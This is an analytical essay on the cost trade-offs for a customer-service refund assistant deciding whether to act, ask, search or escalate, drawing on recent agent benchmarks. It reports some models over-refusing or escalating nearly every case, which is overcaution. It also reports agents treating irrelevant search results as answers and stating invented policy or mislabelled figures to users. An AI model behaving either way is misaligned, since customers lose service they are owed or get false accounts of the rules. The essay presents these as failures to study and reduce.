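*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) shows what can happen when people settle an unclear policy one case at a time. It audits τ²-bench, which tests AI agents that serve simulated customers under written airline and retail policies. Each task has one answer that counts as correct. Cao found that clauses with more than one defensible reading affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks.

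One of these clauses bars passengers from changing basic economy flights. Another lets them change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade to economy first and then change the flight. The correct answer is to do this in one task and to refuse in another.

The benchmark's maintainers revised 29 of the airline tasks for τ³-bench, the next version, including all seven that Cao had identified. They changed the simulated customers' instructions or the expected answers, but did not change the policies. One customer now asks for the upgrade followed by the flight change, and the other refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. The policies still give an agent no rule to follow for other customers in the same situation.

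Cao proposes adding a sentence that tells agents not to suggest an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for it. That sentence would make both existing answers correct and also cover future customers. The two answers may therefore seem to conflict mainly because the reason for the difference wasn't stated. Similarly, if a retailer saved only "bereavement, day 45: pay" and "bereavement, day 50: refuse", an assistant couldn't tell whether the second reviewer disagreed with the first or had noticed something different about the case. A ruling should record the reason along with the decision so that assistants can tell which it was.

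Cao suggests similar sentences for two other groups of clauses, and the three additions would cover six of the seven affected tasks. The unclear clauses also seem to make agents less consistent. When Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, results for the same model and task varied 1.62 times as much on the affected tasks as on the others. The average success rate was 37% on the affected tasks and 51% on the rest, although that gap came mostly from GPT-5. These figures are rough because they rely on only seven affected tasks and one author's judgement of which readings are defensible.

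Retail had two unclear clauses, but they didn't affect any results. The software changed an order's status after the first modification and then rejected further changes, so agents never had to interpret the rule. If a limit is simple enough to program, a retailer can build it into the refund system instead of relying on the assistant to find and follow a ruling. This would work for a limit set as a fixed number of days, but hardly for a rule that depends on hardship.

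### When a ruling freezes a mistake

A mistake in a written ruling affects every case the ruling covers. If reviewers who are right 90% of the time decide 100 bereavement cases separately, they will make about ten mistakes. If the first reviewer's decision settles all 100, there is a 90% chance of no mistakes and a 10% chance of a hundred. The expected cost is $600 either way, but with the written ruling the retailer has a one-in-ten chance of losing $6,000. Separate decisions also produce disagreements, which might alert the retailer to a problem. Without them, a mistake could last for years.

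The first person to interpret a clause may well get it wrong. The τ²-bench airline policy lets an agent offer compensation to a passenger who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel, after making the change or cancellation. The original annotator decided that a passenger who changed nothing was still due a certificate. The maintainers later reversed this in both tasks that Cao traces to that clause. If the airline had written the annotator's reading into its policy, every agent would have paid compensation that the maintainers later decided wasn't due.

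Getting a second opinion before the ruling takes effect can save money if the ruling will apply to several later cases. Another reviewer decides the first case without seeing the original decision, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. If the reviewers are independent and each is right 90% of the time, a third is needed in 18% of cases, so the extra opinions cost $11.80 on average. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, which lowers the expected error cost of each later case from $6 to $1.68. By the third later case, the expected savings exceed the cost of the extra opinions. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because reviewers with the same training may misread the policy in the same way.

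The retailer can also keep checking the ruling after it takes effect by sending every twentieth bereavement case to a reviewer who decides it without seeing the ruling. This averages $0.50 per case. Suppose the retailer took no second opinion, so there is a 10% chance that the ruling is wrong. Over 200 later cases, never checking would cost $1,200 in expected errors. With the checks, a wrong ruling would last about 22 cases on average, and the expected total would be roughly $100 for reviews plus $133 for errors. Reviewers will sometimes disagree with a correct ruling, so a disagreement should prompt a second look before anyone changes the ruling.

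Even a correct ruling can do harm if the assistant applies it to a case it doesn't cover. Suppose a customer misses the deadline because she was in hospital, and the assistant finds the bereavement ruling. A reviewer might well treat the two cases alike, but the retailer has decided only about bereavement. If the assistant tells her that the retailer's policy covers hospital stays, or that it excludes them, it is inventing policy. It should send her case to a reviewer with the bereavement ruling and the reason for it, so that the reviewer can decide whether the same reason applies.

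## Comparing the harms of the wrong remedy

A wrong remedy does little damage if the assistant notices that it failed and tries another. A needless question, for example, wastes only $1. But if the assistant acts as though the answer settled the doubt, it is still guessing, and a guess costs $24 on average. We can calculate both losses for every gap and every remedy from the refund prices.

### Every remedy for every gap

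Most of the earlier calculations assumed that customers always answer correctly. From here on, asking about a missing fact leads to the right decision 95% of the time, because a few customers misremember or lie. Finding the holiday memo leads to the right decision 90% of the time, because the assistant may misread it. A reviewer is still right in about 90% of contested cases and about 95% of the others. If it's unclear whether the boots have been worn, she also has to ask the customer, which adds $1. If a remedy can't settle the gap, the assistant is still right 60% of the time.

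| Option | Missing fact | Missing rule knowledge | Contested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.4 × 60 = $24 | 0.4 × 60 = $24 | 0.4 × 60 = $24 |
| Ask | 0.05 × 60 + 1 = $4 | 0.4 × 60 + 1 = $25 | 0.4 × 60 + 1 = $25 |
| Retrieve | 0.4 × 60 + 0.10 = $24.10 | 0.1 × 60 + 0.10 = $6.10 | 0.4 × 60 + 0.10 = $24.10 |
| Escalate | 0.05 × 60 + 10 + 1 = $14 | 0.05 × 60 + 10 = $13 | 0.1 × 60 + 10 = $16 |

The most expensive mistake is to search the guidance to find out whether the boots are worn and then decide without knowing, which costs $20.10 more than asking the user. The least expensive is to escalate a case that the memo would have settled, which costs $6.90 more than searching.

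Wang and colleagues measure the harm of a decision by its expected excess cost, which is how much the decision raises the total expected cost if the agent acts optimally afterwards. By this measure, asking the customer about the holiday extension costs $1, because the assistant can still search and find the memo. If it decides the case straight after her reply, the total is $25 instead of $6.10. Of that $18.90 difference, $1 comes from asking the question and $17.90 from deciding without searching.

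### One remedy for an unknown gap

Suppose the assistant can't tell which gap it faces and can use only one remedy before it decides. It estimates a 50% chance that it is missing a fact, a 30% chance that it doesn't know the relevant rule and a 20% chance that the meaning is contested.

| Option | Sum | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.5 × 24 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.2 × 24 | $24.00 |
| Ask | 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 25 | $14.50 |
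| Retrieve | 0.5 × 24.10 + 0.3 × 6.10 + 0.2 × 24.10 | $18.70 |
| Escalate | 0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 13 + 0.2 × 16 | $14.10 |

Escalating is the best choice even though a missing fact is the most likely gap, because a reviewer helps with all three gaps and a question is useless half the time. But escalating is only 40 cents better than asking. Asking would be better if a longer queue added 50 cents to the price of a review, or if the chance of a missing fact rose to 52% and the other two chances shrank in proportion.

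An assistant that always knew which gap it faced would pay

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6.10 + 0.2 × 16 = $7.03

Perfect diagnosis is therefore worth $14.10 − $7.03 = $7.07 per case, half the cost of the best single move.

### Trying the remedies in turn

The assistant can get nearly all of that benefit without a diagnosis. It searches first, asks the customer if the search fails, and escalates if her answer doesn't settle the case either. If every failure is visible, the costs are:

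- missing fact: 0.10 + 4 = $4.10
- missing rule knowledge: $6.10
- contested meaning: 0.10 + 1 + 16 = $17.10

The average cost is 0.5 × 4.10 + 0.3 × 6.10 + 0.2 × 17.10 = $7.30, only 27 cents more than with perfect diagnosis. The extra 27 cents comes from failed searches and needless questions.

If a system diagnoses the gap and then uses a single remedy, and its wrong diagnoses fall equally on the other two gaps, it would have to be right 98% of the time to match the $7.30. It would have to be right 46% of the time to match escalating everything.

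### When the assistant doesn't notice a failure

The $7.30 depends on the assistant recognising an irrelevant search result. Suppose it mistakes 30% of them for an answer and acts on them. A missing fact then costs 0.7 × 4.10 + 0.3 × 24.10 = $10.10, and a contested case costs 0.7 × 17.10 + 0.3 × 24.10 = $19.20. The average rises to

0.5 × 10.10 + 0.3 × 6.10 + 0.2 × 19.20 = $10.72

Each extra percentage point of unnoticed failures adds about 11 cents to the cost of the sequence. When unnoticed failures reach 60%, the sequence costs as much as escalating every case immediately. These figures assume that the assistant is still right 60% of the time after reading the irrelevant text. If the text misled it into being right only 40% of the time, immediate escalation would be cheaper once unnoticed failures reached about 34%.

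Most of the language models tested in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) often made this mistake. The models answered questions about Indian mutual funds using a lookup tool that returned a single vaguely named figure. In one test, the question was how much new money had flowed into a category of funds, but the tool returned the change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported that figure as the inflow, overstating the true amount by a factor of 2.9. When the tool returned the wrong quantity, seven of the eight models gave a wrong answer 69–90% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 30% of the time and usually pointed out the gap or asked. The researchers had told the models to use any data provided, but in a separate run the models mislabelled figures just as often without that instruction.

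Other tests found much lower rates. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model received three true but off-topic passages with instructions to answer only from them, and it declined in all 147 runs. The same caution led it to decline questions it could answer from memory. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from three document collections. Agents using an ordinary mixed search gave unsupported wrong answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for agents that searched for exact words and combinations of words. The paper attributes the difference to exact search failing more clearly, since repeated empty results suggest the answer isn't there, while a looser search keeps returning related text.

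The table applies these rates to the refund sequence. It also includes the three commercial systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested with questions their documents couldn't answer.

| Test | Failures treated as answers | Refund cost at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *In RAG We Trust?*, off-topic passages | 0% | $7.30 |
| *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, exact-word search | 8% | $8.25 |
| *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, mixed search | 13% | $8.76 |
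| Do Rosario and colleagues, CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI | 17–22% | $9.20–9.83 |
| Yadav and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | $10.72 |
| Yadav and colleagues, seven other models | 69–90% | $15.17–17.56 |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, Google | 98% | $18.49 |

The tests differ in difficulty and in their definitions of failure, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that 30% is a plausible figure and that some systems would do better to escalate everything. A source link under the answer is little protection against error. In a study by do Rosario and colleagues, most wrong answers came with retrieved evidence attached, typically text that didn't settle the question.

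A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the answers. When it could see the data and a description of what each field measured, it identified 40 of 44 mislabelled figures but also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers. At those rates, a check on the refund assistant's searches would cut the loss from unnoticed failures from $3.42 to $0.31 per case, but rejecting correct memos would add $0.67. The check would be less useful for contested rules. The judge accepted 42 of the 52 answers that chose one reading of a vague question without saying so, which is the same mistake as telling a customer that "hardship" means money trouble.

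### Noticing a failure and carrying on

An assistant may recognise that a search has failed and still keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs and asked them, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. The agents called 97–100% of the results useless, though the figure fell as low as 76% for some models when the results were on topic but lacked the answer. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of steps.

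Some agents didn't switch search tools even when the researchers gave them a working backup and the prompt suggested using it if the main tool wasn't useful. Two models switched at the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt worked only partly at best, and showing three of the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on that count.

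Taking the decision away from the model worked. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the surrounding software allowed it only to answer. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested on fewer questions, and its gain was too small to be conclusive.

The failures were simulated, and most of the models were small. Still, a retailer that wants the $7.30 sequence should probably program the hand-over, because an assistant that recognises a useless result but never asks about the boots does as much harm as one that believes the result. After the last permitted search, the software would remove the search tool, leaving the assistant to ask the customer or escalate.

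### Asking first as insurance

The assistant could also ask the customer before it searches. If it notices every failed search, asking first costs $7.55 instead of $7.30, because it asks 30 more needless questions per hundred cases. But asking first also settles most missing facts before a search can mislead anyone. If the assistant mistakes 30% of irrelevant results for answers, asking first costs $8.03 and searching first costs $10.72. Asking first is cheaper once this error rate exceeds about 2.6%.

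An assistant can also mistake a customer's opinion for a rule. If it did so 30% of the time, on top of its mistakes with search results, asking first would cost $9.97 and searching first would cost $11.06.

A question may also help the assistant search, a benefit the sums leave out. *DSABench* (2026) tested whether agents could work out which databases a request required, which could depend on what the user meant. One clarifying question raised the share of exactly right choices from 18–20% to 58–61%. Similarly, the refund assistant might learn by asking that the boots were a Christmas gift, and search for "Christmas returns" instead of "late returns".

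### Ranking the failures

The next table shows how much each of four failures adds to the cost of a hundred cases with the same mix of gaps, for an assistant that searches first. Each row assumes that only that failure occurs. The $7.30 already includes the cost of the needless questions.

| Failure | Sum | Extra cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Needless questions in contested cases | 20 × $1 | $20 |
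| Invented policy from 30% of irrelevant results | 15 × $20 + 6 × $7 | $342 |
| Reviewer approves everything unread | 20 × $18 | $360 |
| Queue runs at 9.5 arrivals an hour instead of 8 | 20 × $30 | $600 |

Inventing a policy costs $20 when a $1 question would have settled the case, but only $7 when the alternative was an expensive review. An unread review loses the full $18 that a real one would save. In the last row, each escalation adds $32 of delay instead of $2, and that cost grows without limit once arrivals reach ten an hour.

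Invented policy and unread reviews do almost the same harm. If the reviewer examines more than one case in twenty, unread reviews do less harm than invented policy. Invented policy is also worse than the table shows, because the same false rule can reach many customers and discourages them from objecting. Invented policy also shortens the queue, because six of the twenty contested cases never reach the reviewer.

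Different prices change the order:

| Prices | Needless questions | Invented policy | Unread reviews | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | $20 | $342 | $360 | $600 |
| A mistake costs $120 | $20 | $765 | $720 | $600 |
| An hour's wait costs $0.40 | $20 | $348 | $360 | $300 |
| A question costs $10 | $200 | $153 | $360 | $600 |

Invented policy becomes more harmful than unread reviews once a mistake costs about $77, and it becomes the worst of the four at about $97, when it passes the queue. If freezing the return deadline while customers wait halves the cost of waiting, as assumed earlier, the queue drops from most harmful to third.

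Needless questions would cost more in total than invented policy only if each cost more than about $8.85. Under the earlier estimate of a question's cost, that would require about 23% of customers to give up when the assistant asks one. An assistant that asks too many questions could also reach the same total, since four needless questions in every case would cost $400 per hundred cases.

### Are needless questions really so cheap?

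*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that information is missing, instead treats asking too much as just as bad as asking too little, because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Fifty questions are too many, and would cost $50 at the refund prices, but that doesn't make one needless question as bad as one missed question. Failing to ask about the boots costs $20 more than asking, so a refund assistant could ask twenty needless questions to avoid missing one useful one.

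Yadav and colleagues also had a small open model check whether each figure matched the question before it answered. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but the model asked the user 33 times instead of once. It asked in 21 of 53 cases even when fully labelled data made a question unnecessary. They estimated that this check was better than asking every time only if a needless question did at least half as much harm as a wrong answer. At the refund prices, the ratio is one sixtieth, so asking every time would be better.

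Limiting questions has a similar drawback. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, a cap of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, and agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned without a cap. If a cap made the refund assistant lose 6–14% of its correct decisions, mistakes would cost roughly $3.40 to $8 more per case. The cap would have to save at least four questions per case to be worthwhile.

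Needless questions can also make the final decision worse, which is a more serious objection. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that, on two sets of ambiguous questions, the strategy with the longest conversations was about 4 percentage points less accurate than using no strategy. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who asked agents to carry out tasks on websites. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask something before acting, its success rate on action tasks with complete instructions fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the task.

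An 11-point loss of accuracy would add about $6.70 to the $1 cost of a question, which would make needless questions almost as costly as invented policy. But the loss amounts to four tasks out of 36, and the scoring used the original instructions, so some agents may have failed because they did what the user had just asked.

### PROUR: asking the user or checking the records

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe PROUR, a system they built that looks for the source of a doubt before trying to resolve it. At each step, PROUR chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the company's records or policy. The researchers tested it on τ-bench, the original version of the airline and retail benchmark that Cao audited.

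GPT-5.5 first classified 19,022 steps where something was uncertain, taken from earlier τ-bench conversations, and people checked the labels. In 89.1% of the steps, the missing information was "world-side", meaning the agent could get it from records, policy, calculation or the conversation itself. The other 10.9% were "user-side" and concerned what the user wanted. At 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

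With this mix, a diagnosis would be worth much less than in the refund example. Suppose 89.1% of refund cases needed only a search, 10.9% needed a question, and none were contested. Searching every time would cost $8.06, perfect diagnosis would cost $5.87, and searching then asking would cost $5.88. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted steps, not cases. Only 596 of the steps (3%) were about finding a rule. Far more involved identifying a customer or an order, or looking up its current state.

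PROUR measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately:

1. A language model makes five independent guesses at what the user wants.
2. It proposes four possible next actions for each guess, pools them, and estimates how likely each action is under each guess.
3. It averages the five sets of probabilities and computes the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
4. It computes the entropy under each guess separately and averages the five results. This is the world-side uncertainty.
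5. It subtracts the world-side uncertainty from the total. The remainder is the user-side uncertainty.

If the user-side figure is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the world-side figure is above 0.20, it checks the records. If neither figure is above its threshold, it acts. The agent considers the user-side figure first because what it should look up may depend on what the user wants.

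Suppose a customer writes only "These boots are wrong", and three of the agent's five guesses are that she wants a refund and two are that she wants an exchange. If the agent is certain what to do next under each guess, the world-side figure is 0 and the user-side figure is 0.67 (with natural logarithms), so the agent asks. Suppose instead that she clearly wants a refund, but the agent hasn't seen the holiday memo and thinks paying and refusing are equally likely under every guess. The user-side figure is then 0 and the world-side figure is 0.69, so the agent searches.

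The bereavement case would produce the same two figures. The doubt is about the rule, not what the customer wants, so PROUR would search for a definition that nobody has written. It would probably search in the worn boots case too, because its user-side category covers goals and preferences, not facts about the case. Its checker returns "insufficient evidence" if it finds nothing, which makes the failure visible, and the agent can still ask the customer in an ordinary reply. But PROUR has no category for contested meaning, and escalation isn't one of its routes.

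### What routing added

The researchers compared PROUR with versions that could only ask or only check, and with one that used a direct instruction to choose a route instead of the entropy calculation.

| Method | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without help | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Asks only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
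| Checks only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Chooses by instruction | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

The version that could only ask did better on average than the one that could only check, even though nearly nine in ten uncertain steps were world-side. That agrees with the refund example, where the remedy for the most likely gap wasn't the best single move. The agent could already look things up with its ordinary tools, so extra checking may have added little. On a later version of the benchmark, checking alone did better than asking alone, with 26.27% against 24.83%. PROUR led there too, with 29.00%.

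PROUR's lead over asking alone is 3 percentage points, or about five of the 165 tasks, averaged over three runs. The models were also small, with an 8-billion-parameter model serving as the agent, the simulated user and the checker, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model writing the questions. But the benefit isn't limited to weak agents, since success with a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 37.12% without help to 48.20% with PROUR.

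The researchers chose the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.20 because that pair best reproduced the correct labels on 240 retail steps set aside for tuning, using a score that ignores prices and gives asking, checking and acting equal weight. They had to retune the thresholds for another model, GLM-4-32B, which raised its success from 33.26% to 37.00%, a larger gain than PROUR's lead over asking alone. In the refund case, misroutings cost between $6.90 and $20.10, so thresholds based on prices would accept more of the cheap ones to avoid the expensive ones. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) does weigh a reviewer's labour against the cost of a mistake, but its agent can't ask about a fact or look anything up.

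On τ-bench, PROUR also had little need to search for rules, because the agent's instructions contained the whole policy. The researchers did not use *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a newer banking test in which agents have to search documents for the bank's rules. Its instructions allow a transfer to a human only when the agent is sure there is nothing else it can do. For a contested refund, trying everything else first adds only $1.10 to the $16 cost of a review, provided the agent notices that its search has failed. If it mistakes a page about hardship for a definition, it will believe it can handle the case itself. Under the bank's default instructions, the customer would then have to ask for a human four times.

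## Where the numbers come from and whose costs count

Every price in the refund case is invented. A retailer using the same formulas would have to replace each one with an estimate, which it could usually get from its own records or a small experiment. But the records are easy to misread, and some of the costs fall on people who have no say in how the retailer adds them up.

### Counting mistakes and pricing them

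Complaints and appeals reveal only the mistakes that customers noticed and had the patience to pursue. Suppose the assistant refuses 1,000 refunds, 50 customers appeal, and a reviewer reverses 30 of those refusals. The reversals amount to 60% of the appeals but only 3% of the refusals, and neither figure is the error rate.

To estimate the error rate, the retailer can pick 100 of the refusals at random and have a reviewer decide them again without seeing the first decision. If she disagrees with 20 and is right 95% of the time, about four of those disagreements are her own mistakes, and she has missed about one of the assistant's mistakes. The corrected error rate is about 17%. This means roughly 170 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and appeals reversed only 30 of them.

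In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to weigh different reversal rates when deciding whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. Critics of the existing procedure pointed to a reversal rate of 58.6% among decisions that recipients had appealed after a first reconsideration. The Court thought the 12.2% rate for all denials was more relevant. Excluding mistakes that officials corrected at reconsideration, usually within about two months, lowered the rate to 3.3%. Recipients could also submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time. All three figures leave out people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed.

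The retailer also needs the cost of each mistake. For a wrong refund, that is the money paid out minus what the returned boots will fetch. For a wrong refusal, it is the refund the customer should have had, the time she spends complaining, and the profit on whatever she would have bought later. The retailer can estimate that lost profit by comparing the later spending of wrongly refused customers with that of similar customers who got their money. Spending varies a lot between customers, so this takes a large sample.

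### What questions and reviews cost

Some customers abandon their requests whether or not the assistant asks them anything. To isolate the effect of a question, the retailer can ask it of a random half of customers and compare the dropout rates. If 4% leave without the question and 5% with it, the question drives away 1% of customers. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 6,700 customers in each half. If the assistant needed to ask the question, skipping it costs $20 each time, so the experiment would cost $134,000. Adding an unnecessary question to requests that are already clear would cost only $6,700, although customers may react differently when a question seems pointless.

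A cheaper option is to ask customers what they would pay to skip a question, but the retailer will mostly hear from those who stayed, and people don't always act on such answers. A real offer gives better evidence. If a $1 coupon is just enough to get half of customers to answer an optional question, the typical customer values avoiding the effort at about a dollar.

The labour cost of a review depends on the time between opening a case and deciding it, excluding time in the queue. The retailer should use the mean handling time. If nine cases take four minutes each and a tenth takes 24, the reviewer has worked for an hour, so at $80 an hour the average review costs $8. Using the median of four minutes would put the cost at only $5.33. Handling times are also misleading if the reviewer has stopped checking. If she approves half of her cases within seconds, a review seems to cost about $4,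 but she prevents only half as many mistakes.

### Why the log of escalated cases misleads

The retailer already has a reviewer's verdict on every escalated case, but a manager who relies on those verdicts instead of paying for audits can misjudge the assistant's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues found that an assistant that learns only from escalated cases can likewise get stuck with a wrong estimate of its own accuracy.

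Suppose 1,000 refund requests come in. The assistant escalates 400, and reviewers find that its proposals were right in 240 of them (60%). It decides the other 600 alone and gets 540 right. Of the 60 it gets wrong, 50 are holiday returns that it refused with high confidence because it had never seen the memo.

In the 600 cases the assistant decided alone, the average loss is $6. Reviewing such a case costs $13, including the cost of the reviewer's occasional mistakes, so escalating all 600 would add $4,200 in costs. A manager who applied the 60% to every case would put the average loss from acting alone at $24 and wrongly conclude that the assistant should escalate much more often.

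The log also contains nothing about the holiday returns, because none of them reached a reviewer. Those 50 wrong refusals cost $3,000. A random audit of 60 of the 600 cases would probably find about five of them, with less than a 1% chance of missing them all. At $8 per case, the audit would cost $480.

The accuracy figure in the log can also change even if the assistant stays the same. On a busy day, a threshold that adjusts to the queue passes only the most doubtful cases to reviewers, who overturn a larger share of them.

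An audit can check doubtful decisions more often than confident ones if the retailer corrects for the difference afterwards. Suppose the retailer checks one in ten of 1,000 doubtful decisions and one in fifty of 5,000 confident ones, which makes 100 checks of each kind. It finds 20 mistakes in the first group and 2 in the second. Multiplying these by 10 and 50 gives an estimated 200 and 100 mistakes, or 5% of the 6,000 decisions. Without the correction, the estimate would be 22 out of 200, or 11%.

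### What to measure first

Few of these inputs need a precise estimate, because precision matters only when plausible values would lead to different decisions. For each input, the retailer can hold the others fixed and calculate the value at which another option becomes cheaper. It should first measure the inputs for which it considers that value plausible.

The table does this for the decision to escalate a contested refund instead of guessing. The plausible ranges are invented.

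| Input | Value so far | Escalation stops paying | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | $60 | below $33 | $40–$120 |
| Assistant's accuracy | 60% | above 73% | 50–70% |
| Reviewer's accuracy when she examines a case | 90% | below 77% | 80–95% |
| Labour per review | $8 | above $16 | $6–$12 |
| Cases arriving per hour | 8 | above 9.1 | 7–9 |
| Share of cases the reviewer examines | 100% | below 56% | 20–100% |

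Review quality is the only input that can change the decision by itself, so the retailer should measure it first. Suppose the retailer thinks the reviewer is equally likely to examine all of her cases or only 20% of them. Escalating then gains either $8 or −$6.40 per case, which averages $0.80. If the retailer knew which it was, it would escalate in the first situation and let the assistant act in the second, for an average gain of $4. By the value-of-information formula, knowing is worth the difference, which is $3.20 per case, or $3,200 over a thousand contested cases. Planting ten mistakes at $10 each would cost $100 and would almost always be enough to find out, because a reviewer who examines every case catches about nine of them and one who examines 20% catches about two.

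By the same test, deciding whether to ask about worn boots doesn't require the expensive experiment on abandonment. Guessing would be cheaper only if the question cost more than $21, which would mean that more than half of customers gave up when asked.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that reverse the decision to escalate. If a mistake costs $40 instead of $60, a review of a contested case still saves 0.3 × $40 = $12, which is more than its $10 price. If the assistant is right 70% of the time and a mistake still costs $60, a review also saves 0.2 × $60 = $12. But if both changes apply, a review saves only 0.2 × $40 = $8, and escalating loses money.

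Multiplying every price by the same number doesn't change which option is cheapest. The retailer therefore only needs to know that a mistake costs more than 3.3 times as much as an escalation, not that it costs exactly $60. A ratio like this is short enough to put in the assistant's instructions.

### Do language models follow a stated cost ratio?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families. The models had to predict human decisions or ratings from four datasets: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, reported separately, covered whom a self-driving car should save in an accident.

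Each test had two turns. The model first made a prediction, usually using a statistic such as "91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved". It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the statistic to find the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never falls to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even if the statistic were 100%. Size and family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

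These tests specified no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a retailer that installed one of these models without checking would also adopt its threshold. For refunds with a perfect reviewer, where the threshold is 83%, GPT-5-mini would decide too many cases itself and Llama 3.3 70B would escalate too many.

The researchers also estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, noted how often the model escalated, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate before. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The measure is indirect because it assumes that a model's own confidence affects escalation in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt. Averages could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence was 80%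 and its accuracy 78%, but its confidence was up to 38 points too low on some kinds of loan and up to 27 points too high on some kinds of comment.

They then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
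| Cost ratio added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen made little use of the ratio unless it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini, which always reasons a little, improved with either the ratio or more reasoning, and most with both. The runs with Qwen's reasoning switched on used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less certain. The scoring also counts every wrong choice as one error, even though acting at 74% accuracy costs only 4% more than escalating and acting at 50% costs twice as much as escalating.

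Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model almost always made the choice with the lower expected cost, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and even on the film dataset, which they had left out of training.

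Without the accuracy statistic, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This hardly matters at a cost ratio of 50, because almost any realistic accuracy calls for escalation, but at a ratio of 4 the score fell to 48–68%. A few lines of ordinary code could also do the arithmetic, so the retailer would gain more from audits that supply a real accuracy figure than from training the model to multiply.

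The self-driving dilemmas are closer to the bereavement case, because people disagree about the answer even when they know all the facts. The six models tested on them escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, with or without a statistic. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which usually acted once its accuracy passed about 56%, escalated 68% of the dilemmas at a prediction accuracy of 61%. The service agents that Borkakoty and colleagues tested on unclear return policies escalated only 16% of requests. One possible reason is that the dilemma test included an explicit question about whether to escalate, while the customers' refund requests did not.

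### The case for putting a price on errors

Lawyers and economists debated how to weigh these costs long before chatbots existed. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, treated the aim of legal procedure as minimising the sum of the cost of wrong decisions and the direct cost of reaching decisions. The direct cost includes the time of the people in the dispute as well as that of judges and lawyers. On this view, society shouldn't spend another dollar on procedure if it would prevent only 99 cents' worth of error.

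Posner applied this method to whether someone facing deportation or the loss of a licence should get a trial-type hearing. One multiplies the extra chance of a mistake without a hearing by the harm the mistake would do, then compares the result with the cost of the hearing. The same calculation applies to deciding whether to escalate a refund to a human. Posner conceded that such estimates would rarely be better than "crude approximations", but preferred them to a "purely visceral sense of fairness". He also thought the method could serve laws with aims other than efficiency, provided that one could in principle put a price on failing to apply those laws.

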